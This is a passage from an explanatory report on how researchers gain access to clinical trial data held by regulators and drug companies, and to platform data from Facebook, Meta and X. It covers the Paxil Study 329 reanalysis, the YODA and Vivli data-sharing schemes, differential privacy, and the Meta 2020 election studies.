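This rule is probably about as favourable as researchers could expect, but it covers only documents that an EU body holds and gives nobody a right to search a company's own archive. Companies can also delay release for several years by suing, even if they lose. The EMA made its decisions on PTC and MSD in November 2015, but the General Court suspended them while it heard the cases, and the final judgments came more than four years after the decisions.

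### Publishing reports without a request

Answering requests one at a time is slow, and only the person who asked receives the documents. In 2014 the EMA adopted a second policy, Policy 0070, to publish trial reports online without waiting for a request. According to Citeline's *Wait over for landmark EMA policy on trial data access*, the policy applies to applications submitted after 1 January 2015. The EMA published the first reports, more than 100, in October 2016.

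For each drug the process works roughly like this:

1. The company applies for approval and sends the EMA its complete clinical reports.
2. Around the time of the decision, the EMA asks the company for a second copy with proposed redactions. The company must justify each passage that it wants to remove as commercially confidential, and explain how it has anonymised the patients.
3. The EMA reviews the proposals. It can reject a commercial redaction, and the final decision is the agency's.
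4. The EMA publishes the summaries and study reports. It does not publish individual participant data.

The third step matters most because a public body decides on the edits that the company drafts, whereas Roche's offer in April 2013 left the editing to Roche. Patient privacy takes more judgement than commercial secrecy, because a 40-year-old man in a large trial of a blood pressure drug is hard to identify, but a child in a trial of a rare disease at one hospital may not be. *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (Henry-Eude, 2025) lists the number of participants, the rarity of the disease and the number of trial sites among the factors the agency considers.

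An early draft of the EMA's policy would have let researchers read the reports only on a screen. The Tamiflu team objected on the BMJ's blog that nobody can work this way with thousands of pages that need constant cross-checking and annotation. They also feared that companies could silence critics by suing them for "misuse of data". The EMA relented on the first point, and the final policy lets people download reports for academic and other non-commercial research. Users must register and agree not to try to identify patients or use the reports to get a competing drug approved.

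The EMA suspended publication under the policy in 2018, when it was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and the COVID-19 pandemic prolonged the break. It made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, which Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* describes as a success that strengthened the case for a restart. The agency restarted the policy in September 2023, beginning with drugs that contain a new active substance, and the first new reports appeared in January 2024.

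The suspension shows that access is less secure when it rests on an agency's own policy than when it rests on a law. The EMA could suspend Policy 0070 when it was short of staff and time because no statute obliged it to publish. Researchers could still request reports during those years under Regulation 1049/2001, which the EMA had no power to suspend. But for most drugs that the EMA assessed between the suspension and September 2023, researchers still have to request the reports.

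The current scope is much wider. Covington & Burling's *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (2024) explains that from April 2025 the policy also covers new uses of existing drugs, as well as applications that the EMA rejects or the company withdraws. Generic drugs and biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) are still excluded because their applications contain few new trials. The wider scope applies to applications submitted after that date, and the EMA usually takes a year or more to assess one, so the public could expect the first of these reports in about 2026.

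During the policy's first phase, the EMA was "not too bothered" when companies missed deadlines, according to Citeline's *‘Give Us More On Warning On Publishing Our Clinical Data’*. Missed deadlines do less harm under this policy than under the American law on summary results, because the EMA already has the reports. A company can delay publication by redacting slowly, but it can't get rid of the data.

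### Canada's version

A single researcher's lawsuit led to a similar result in Canada. Peter Doshi, of the Tamiflu team, asked the regulator, Health Canada, for trial reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and human papillomavirus vaccines. Health Canada would share them only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, much as Roche had insisted in 2009. He refused and went to court. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court ruled that the demand was unreasonable, partly because the 2014 law that let Health Canada share such data was meant to make drug safety more transparent.

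In 2019 Health Canada started publishing clinical reports under a scheme called Public Release of Clinical Information. As under Policy 0070, the company proposes redactions, the regulator decides on them, and the published reports leave out individual participant data. But the Canadian scheme rests on regulations, which provide that most clinical information stops being confidential once Health Canada has decided on a drug. That should make it harder to suspend than the EMA's policy. The scheme also covers higher-risk medical devices, and people can ask Health Canada to publish reports from older applications. Certara, a company that helps drug makers prepare these documents, expects the EMA to align its policy with the Canadian one, which would let companies redact a report once for both.

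### How much researchers use the reports

There is surprisingly little evidence on how much researchers use the published data. Henry-Eude, who heads the EMA's transparency department, gave a talk on how they use it in September 2025, but her slides contained no usage figures. In 2012 Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other groups that had based a systematic review mostly on regulators' documents. They suggested this was because few researchers had heard of clinical study reports, and because the reports were enormous and hard to get.

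The second reason has partly gone away, but the reports are as long as ever. When one researcher complained that the EMA was releasing redacted reports slowly, in batches, the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* found the pace reasonable because the requests covered several tens of thousands of pages. Reading the reports is also slow work, and the Cochrane review of Tamiflu and Relenza had 12 authors.

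The policy could succeed even with few users. One team can read the reports on behalf of every doctor who prescribes the drug, and companies may describe their trials more carefully in journals if they know somebody could check. Researchers have also checked journal articles against study reports. *Reporting of harms outcomes*, for example, compared how the two kinds of document described the side effects of orlistat, one of the drugs in the original 2007 request.

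A full study report still isn't enough to answer some questions. Dobson and colleagues got individual participant data from Roche and used them to separate patients with confirmed influenza from the rest.

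## Review panels that release patient-level trial data

Neither the American law on summary results nor the EMA's publication policy gives researchers individual participant data, which carry the greatest privacy risk. Some drug and device companies share these data through review panels. The company keeps the records or deposits them on a protected computer system, and researchers submit a written proposal to use them. A panel outside the company decides whether to approve the proposal, and successful applicants sign a contract that limits what they may do with the data.

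The main schemes of this kind are the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli.

### One request, from proposal to publication

Suppose a psychiatrist wants to know whether one of Johnson & Johnson's antipsychotics works less well in older patients. The company has shared trial data through YODA since October 2014. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) describe the process in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. Several of them run YODA, and others work for Johnson & Johnson or Medtronic, YODA's first two partner companies.

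1. The psychiatrist picks trials from a public list, or asks about one that isn't on it. By August 2018 researchers had asked about 207 such trials, and Johnson & Johnson could offer 124. Most of the rest were outside the scheme's scope, unfinished or too recent, or concerned products that regulators had not yet approved.
2. She submits a proposal. Clinical researchers at YODA review it without seeing her name or her funder. They ask whether the question has scientific value and whether the data could answer it.
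3. Johnson & Johnson also sees the proposal without her name. It checks whether the data contain the right variables and whether its own staff have already done a similar analysis. It has no veto, because YODA makes the final decision.
4. Her university signs an agreement with Yale. She gets access for a year, which YODA can extend. She may not try to identify patients or use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes, and she must tell the company about any notable safety finding.
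5. She does the analysis on a secure online platform and can't download the data. YODA grants some exceptions, for example to researchers who need software that the platform can't run.
6. She has to make her findings public, preferably in a journal. YODA posts a summary of the results even if no journal publishes them.

Yale chooses the reviewers and the company pays the whole cost. The company has most of its influence before the process starts, when it agrees which kinds of trial the scheme will cover.

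Vivli, which opened in July 2018, holds data from many companies and universities. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* calls it the largest clinical trial repository in the world. Researchers can download some of its datasets but must analyse others in a secure environment. An independent panel judges requests for Roche's data. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, managed that panel in 2021, according to the data statement in *Fenebrutinib in H1 antihistamine-refractory chronic spontaneous urticaria*. Vivli manages it now.

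Companies on Vivli still set some of the terms. The drug company Eli Lilly withholds genetic data and measurements of how the body processes a drug, according to the data statement in *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*. It offers the remaining data after a journal has accepted the main article or six months after the US and EU have approved the use in question, whichever is later. Read literally, this means researchers might never get the data if regulators reject the drug.

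ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com belongs to a consortium of companies and research funders. *Social media attention and citations of published outputs* counted 2,123 randomised trials on it in January 2020, compared with 334 on YODA six months earlier. A panel can't give researchers a listed or requested dataset until the company has made it available. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* describes one team's application to the site. The form took 30 to 60 minutes, but neither of the two datasets the team wanted was available at first, because one company hadn't prepared its data and the other was still joining the site. The team eventually got both.

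Some companies have a weaker version of this arrangement. At CSL Behring, which makes haemophilia treatments, an internal committee decides on data requests first, and an independent review follows only if the committee refuses (*Natural history of preexisting AAV5 antibodies in adults with hemophilia B*).

### Study 329 and the New York lawsuit

The best-known argument for opening these records comes from a trial of paroxetine, the antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Paxil. Between 1994 and 1998, GSK's predecessor, SmithKline Beecham, ran Study 329 on 275 adolescents with major depression. Each took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. The psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors published the results in a journal in 2001 and described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective".

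An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 wrote that it "should be considered as a failed trial", according to *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015). By the New York Attorney General's count, American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, although the FDA had never approved the drug for them.

The Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. He alleged that the company had conducted at least five studies of Paxil in young people and released only one, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline settles Paxil related suit*. GSK called the charges unfounded but settled that August for $2.5 million.

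The disclosure terms mattered more than the money. GSK had to run an online register of trial results for ten years, with summaries of every trial it had sponsored since 27 December 2000 (Kondro, 2004, *New standard of disclosure set*). It also had to add older trials that were likely to affect a doctor's judgement, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*. GSK said it had already voluntarily posted the full study reports of its Paxil trials in young people on 10 June, E-Commerce Times reported. That was eight days after the lawsuit. The settlement required only summaries, so outsiders still had no right to the patients' records.

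### The 2015 reanalysis

In 2013 Peter Doshi, of the Tamiflu team, and other researchers started an initiative called Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials. They asked companies to correct misreported trials, and encouraged independent teams to do it if the companies wouldn't. GSK had agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle US charges, which included promoting paroxetine unlawfully for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about Study 329 (Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). GSK still declined to correct the article, which it said reflected the authors' "honestly-held views".

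*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalysed the trial. GSK approved the team's analysis plan in about five weeks. The team followed the original protocol, which named two main outcomes: the fall in a patient's score on a depression scale from 0 to 52, and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score halved or dropped to 8 or below.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
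|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Psychiatric side effects rated severe | 32 | 4 | 6 |

Paroxetine beat the placebo by 1.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant and fell short of the 4 points the protocol had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The 2001 article based its favourable conclusion on four outcomes that weren't in the protocol. GSK's study report says these came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. That would be a reasonable defence, but the reanalysis team repeatedly asked the company for the plan and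 never received it.

The harm figures changed largely because of how people had labelled and grouped the side effects. The company's coding system filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". The 2001 article also listed only side effects that affected more than 5% of patients, so splitting a problem across several labels could hide it. If 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine became agitated, and coders recorded four as agitated, four as anxious and four as nervous, each label would cover 4.3% of patients and none would appear in the article, even though 13% had the problem.

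The count of 11 patients calls for some caution because it includes events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. Le Noury and colleagues also accept that other researchers could classify some cases differently, and they ran no significance tests on harms. Still, the gap between 12% of patients on paroxetine and 2% on placebo is large.

Much of this could be found without patients' confidential files. The efficacy results matched the company's study report, which anyone could download from GSK's website, and the count of 11 also came from that report. But the files of 31 patients on paroxetine recorded 23 side effects that were missing from the report's listings, 12 of them psychiatric. The company attributed no withdrawals from paroxetine to suicidality in its report, while the team attributed five after checking the files.

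### Working through a "periscope"

GSK supplied the case report forms, on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress, only through a remote desktop that the researchers called "the periscope". They had to view the roughly 77,000 pages one at a time. They couldn't print or annotate anything, or prepare sets of pages for several people to code independently. The efficacy analysis was also awkward because they had to copy and cross-check between several spreadsheets on a single screen.

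In practice, only one person could do the main reading. Reading the files of 93 patients, roughly a third of the total, took about a thousand hours, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from those files. The team chose patients who had withdrawn from the trial or become suicidal. This was a sensible use of limited time, but nobody on the team checked the files of the other 182 patients.

The researchers named on the 2001 article have denied a related charge, that a ghostwriter wrote it. Critics can also point to the reanalysis team's own interests. David Healy had testified for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK documents for a class action over Study 329. The team disclosed both ties and posted its data tables and code so that others could check the work.

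The journal has never retracted the article. It attached an expression of concern in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and the journal's review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### Medtronic's bone-growth protein

YODA's first test was rhBMP-2, a protein surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. After a public controversy over the protein's side effects, including a possible cancer risk, its manufacturer, Medtronic, agreed in August 2011 to give Yale its trial data. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) explains how the project worked.

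Medtronic paid for the work, but YODA chose the researchers. It contracted teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University, and gave both the same money, time and research aims, along with records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials. The teams didn't communicate with each other, and they sent any questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at YODA. A Medtronic representative could comment on the drafts as one of several peer reviewers. Both teams published in June 2013.

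York found that bones fused about 12% more often with the protein than with a standard bone graft, and that patients had slightly less pain, though too little to matter clinically. Oregon found no consistent advantage in fusion. The two reviews disagree less than these findings suggest, because York pooled all types of operation while Oregon analysed them separately. For one common type, Oregon estimated a 16% improvement, slightly above York's overall figure, but with 637 patients instead of York's 1,078, the result wasn't statistically significant.

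Oregon found that patients who received the protein had about 3.5 times the risk of cancer after two years, though it urged caution because the cases were so varied. York didn't report a two-year figure. By four years, both teams estimated that recipients had roughly double the risk, with margins of error wide enough to include no increase. Oregon concluded that it was hard to say when surgeons should use the protein. York thought surgeons should explain the findings and let patients choose.

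Hiring two teams cost more than hiring one, but it showed which conclusions depended on the analyst's choices. It also made both reviews harder to dismiss as the work of one hostile group.

### How many requests lead to published research

By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. It had approved 90 and rejected none, although it had sent 36 back for revision. Most of the other 10 were withdrawn by the researchers or closed by YODA.

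Getting approval was much easier than finishing the work. Of the 82 projects with access to data, 11 (13%) had led to a publication. Researchers had abandoned another 19, some because of other commitments and some because they lacked the statistical skill to use the secure platform. Most of the rest were still in progress, so the final publication rate is probably well above 13%.

Ross and colleagues point out that researchers had requested 68% of the trials on YODA's list, compared with about 15% of those on platforms that prepare data in advance. This comparison makes YODA look somewhat better than it should. YODA adds a trial to its list when somebody asks for it and the company can supply it, so its list contains more trials that somebody wants.

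Researchers usually wait months for data. *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* requested data from 91 cancer drug trials at 16 companies. The median wait from request to access was 123 days, and the longest was 352. According to Roche's 2026 data statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, approval alone takes two to five months. Researchers can use Roche's data in Vivli's secure environment free for 365 days, after which they pay a daily charge (*Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*).

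Vivli received more than 200 requests in 2020, according to *Clinical Trial Data Sharing for COVID-19–Related Research*. That is far more than YODA received in its first four years with Johnson & Johnson, but few for a repository of Vivli's size.

### Privacy and bad reanalyses

Companies and some researchers have objected to sharing patient-level data mainly because someone might identify a patient, or because an incompetent or hostile analyst might publish a false alarm that scares people away from a good drug.

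YODA's record up to 2018 gives little support to either. YODA had no reports of anyone passing data on, and privacy wasn't the reason Johnson & Johnson couldn't offer any of the 83 trials it withheld. Every project submitted for publication reported the analyses in its original proposal. Only 24 of the 100 requests were to check an earlier result, and most were to answer new questions or combine trials.

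This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the safeguards may be why nothing went wrong, and 11 projects with publications are too few to rule out an occasional bad one. The drawbacks of the safeguards are clearer. Three researchers withdrew their requests to YODA because they couldn't download the data. Others had trouble combining Johnson & Johnson's trials with data from elsewhere, a serious limitation, since almost half of the requests were for that kind of work.

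Screening out analysts with an apparent bias wouldn't be easy, and might not be desirable. YODA's reviewers don't know who wrote a proposal, so they wouldn't have known about Healy's or Jureidini's legal work. A second reanalysis is probably better protection against a bad one. Researchers still revisit influential trials. Most recently, _Restoring STAR*D_ (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed part of a large antidepressant study whose main publications had departed from its protocol.

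### Why companies volunteered

Most of these schemes are voluntary. Medtronic joined YODA during a controversy about its product, and GSK opened the Study 329 files after two legal settlements and a public campaign. Other companies faced more general pressure. The US National Institutes of Health, medical journal editors and the World Health Organization had all called for data sharing, and drug industry trade groups in the US and Europe adopted joint principles on it. A company that expects regulators to require more access has good reason to offer it first, on terms it helps to write.

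Le Noury and colleagues wanted regulators to make access to trial data and protocols compulsory. Medtronic's voluntary offer of its rhBMP-2 data lasted only about two years. After the 2013 reviews, Medtronic let other researchers apply for the data, and YODA approved all four requests it received, two of which led to publications. No one applied after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015.

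## Research programmes run by the social media companies

Until the EU's Digital Services Act, social media companies could, like Medtronic, withdraw data they had shared. No regulator kept a copy of their records that outsiders could request instead.

For years researchers mostly relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software request data from a platform. Facebook's API gave broad access to data, and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, abused it. He ran a personality quiz that collected data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends, who had not consented, and he passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After newspapers exposed this in March 2018, Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

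In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to run a stricter privacy programme. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) traces much of the later narrowing of access to the scandal and to new data protection laws. After these events, Facebook had good reason to be careful with researchers, but it could also cite privacy to refuse requests it disliked. Outsiders have struggled ever since to tell whether a refusal reflects real privacy concerns.

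### Social Science One

Weeks after the scandal broke, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One, which was meant to give academics Facebook's data without giving Facebook control over their findings. Their model divided the academics into two groups (King and Persily 2020). Members of a small commission signed confidentiality agreements and gave up the right to publish what they saw. In exchange, they learned what data the company held and helped choose what to release. Other researchers submitted proposals for academic review and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations paid for the work.

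This solved much of the problem of who picks the researchers, but Facebook still had to produce the data. More than a year and a half later, it had released only a "URL light data set", which Social Science One described as "extremely limited in scientific value" in a statement on the Social Science Research Council's website. The full version came out in February 2020. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers summarising how people had interacted with 38 million web links, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. Researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by month, country, age and gender. The data also included an estimate of political leaning for American users.

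Facebook protected these numbers with differential privacy, which adds random error to each one. Suppose an exact table shows that four women aged 25 to 34 in a small country clicked on a link in one month. Somebody who already knows about three of them learns that there was a fourth, and may guess who she was. If Facebook adds a random number that averages 10 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative, the table might show 13 or −6, and nobody can tell whether the true count was three or four.

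The formal guarantee, called ε-differential privacy, is that adding or removing one click changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. In this example, if the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a common choice), ε is 1/10 and the factor is about 1.105. A published 13 is therefore only 10.5% more likely if the fourth woman clicked than if she didn't. Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*, call their version "action-level" because it protects single actions rather than everything a person did on the site.

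The noise distorts small counts the most. An average error of 10 hardly matters for a link with 10,000 clicks, but it is more than twice the true count for a group with four. Adding groups together helps because the errors partly cancel. Across 400 groups of four clicks each, the true total is 1,600 and the typical error is about 225, or 14%. So researchers could study popular links in large populations fairly well, but not a minor hoax in one age group.

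The noise was meant to hide who clicked on a link, not that the link existed. A blog post by Political Data Science (2020) missed this when it argued that the noise was pointless because the data set listed every link openly. Its complaint that the hurdles made it nearly impossible to study how social media affects elections is harder to dismiss, since researchers had waited almost two years for usable data.

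### Half of the American users were missing

In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data Facebook had given researchers didn't match its published report on its most widely viewed content (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021). Facebook had left out roughly half of its US users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the data covered only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings.

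King said dozens of papers had relied on the flawed data, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook apologised and promised corrected data, which it said would take weeks. Researchers told The Independent that they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk. One reportedly wondered whether the company was undermining them on purpose.

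Sabotage seems unlikely, because the error made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%.

Even 7% was far too high, since a representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen put the figure at 2.5%. Most of the remaining gap arose because Facebook included only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. People share fake news publicly more often than other links they see, so this rule raised the figure. The rule distorted the result more than the mistake did, at least in this analysis. Researchers could allow for the rule because Facebook had disclosed it from the start, but they couldn't allow for missing users they didn't know about,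 and the flawed data circulated for about 19 months.

### How academics and Meta divided the 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, agreed to a more ambitious project in which academics would help design experiments on the feeds of real users. King and Persily recommended professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the academic side, and the two recruited other members of Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

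Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta and the academics designed the experiments together and registered their planned analyses before any data were available. Meta's staff kept the raw data on individual users. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block a result. Meta could still object on privacy or legal grounds.

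The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three of them describe experiments on volunteers who had agreed to let the researchers alter their feeds. Nyhan and colleagues ran one of these experiments, and *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes another. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises all four papers.

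| Change to the feed | What people saw on Facebook | Political attitudes and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's ranking (Guess and colleagues) | Share of content from untrustworthy sources up by more than two-thirds; uncivil content down by almost half | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation; some loss of news knowledge |
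| Fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups (Nyhan and colleagues) | Like-minded content at 36.2% of the feed, against 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures |

The third experiment, with 23,377 users, was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is 3 points on a 100-point scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

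However, these changes lasted three months, during a bitter election, and mostly affected people who had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues accept that they couldn't measure effects that build up slowly. For ethical reasons, they also didn't test increasing like-minded content, which might polarise people even though reducing it didn't make them less polarised.

The project has been slow. Researchers had published six of about 17 planned papers by May 2025, and others came out in 2026. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) tested the removal of political ads for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effects. Another paper, listed by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that networks of deceptive accounts had reached at least 37 million American Facebook users in 2020, but it came out in 2026, after the next presidential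 election.

### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer and sat in on about 350 online meetings. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He explained his reasoning to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

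The academics could check the analysis code and watch a Meta researcher's screen, but they couldn't load the raw data onto their own computers. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that it couldn't have any. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, since another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

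Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. They may have recommended this only because experiments were quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly good for Meta.

Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful "affective" polarisation, meaning dislike of people in the other party. *Science* objected to his reading, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Hardly anyone serious had claimed that social media was the only cause. Clegg's claims about the project's safeguards were better supported. These safeguards included publishing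 the planned analyses and archiving anonymised data for other researchers to check.

Meta also refused to let the academics invent new kinds of feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues later did this without any company's permission in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Their software reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 campaign, using a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Showing people more or less of this material shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This doesn't contradict the Facebook results, because the platform and the intervention were both different, but it does suggest that the experiments Meta ruled out were worth doing.

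### The dispute over emergency changes

Meta had altered its algorithm during the 2020 experiments. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Their control group was supposed to represent Facebook's normal algorithm, but for much of the study it had a version that Meta had temporarily changed to limit such claims.

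Bagchi and colleagues used Social Science One's links data to estimate the effect, and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

By a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed without the emergency changes might still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, but by something like 22% to 32% instead of 41%. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. But they probably affected only a little over half of the period, which would put the figure nearer 68. The two teams also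 defined "untrustworthy" differently, so these estimates are only approximate.

The finding on polarisation is harder to adjust. If the emergency changes calmed the control group, the usual algorithm could be more polarising than a chronological feed without the experiment detecting it. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment, because Facebook's algorithm ranked both groups' feeds and the changes should have affected both.

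In partial defence of Guess and colleagues, their original paper acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system, and *The New York Times* had reported on one of the most important emergency measures at the time. But the researchers should also have told readers that the algorithm changed midway. *Science* published the letter with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), which said that the measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

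The argument has since widened to include the company's role in the data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, argues that when researchers rely on a platform's own classifiers, others can't replicate their findings. For example, Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook classifier to label people as liberal or conservative, though they disclosed this.

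Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could change its feed to influence a study, because outsiders still don't know the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes. They don't show that Meta did this. They were able to raise the problem because Meta had shared a second data set and had no say over their paper. Meta had not updated that data set since 2022.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

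Some researchers asked users for data directly instead of going through the companies. Thousands of volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser extension from the Ad Observatory at New York University (NYU). The extension copied the political advertisements that Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one.

Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020 that the extension would break its terms of service, and in October it gave them 45 days to stop. It disabled their accounts in August 2021. *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gave the company's reasons, which were that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who had not installed it. Facebook had also offered the team its own data on election ad targeting, which it called more comprehensive, but the team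 had declined.

This argument had some merit after Cambridge Analytica, because Kogan's quiz had also used one person's consent to collect another person's data. But the two tools collected different data. Damon McCoy, one of the NYU researchers, replied that the "users" Facebook was protecting were advertisers who had agreed to make their ads public, according to Security Boulevard's *Facebook Vs. NYU and Transparency* (2021). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and consent process before recommending it, and rejected Facebook's claims in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argued that Facebook was right on the core issue but had handled it very badly.

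Facebook's legal justification was weaker than its privacy argument. Clark wrote that the company had acted "in line with" its privacy programme under the FTC's order. Two days later Levine, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to correct any impression that the order had required the ban. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), he said that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" and that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then a Facebook spokesman had conceded that the order was not the reason for disabling the accounts, according to *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*. The FTC's letter didn't order Facebook to restore them.

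### X's prices and lawsuits

Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study, because it gave academics free access to millions of public posts a month through its API. Free access ended in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, which is now called X. *Wired* reported that access packages for institutions would start at $42,000 a month, far beyond most research budgets.

Musk said that scammers and bots were abusing the free service. X also had a commercial reason. Scott and Seiling note that companies now want human writing to train AI models, so platforms have restricted access to their data or made it very expensive. This is normal for a valuable asset, but a sociologist who wants the same posts can't afford a price set for AI companies.

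In July 2023, X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit critic that had reported on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X argued that CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping (collecting posts with automated software), and accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed.

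The judge's decision doesn't give researchers a general right to scrape, and winning a case can be expensive. Media Matters, another nonprofit that X has sued, said it had spent millions of dollars on its defence. In December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had stopped X from pursuing lawsuits against it in Ireland and Singapore as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

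### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

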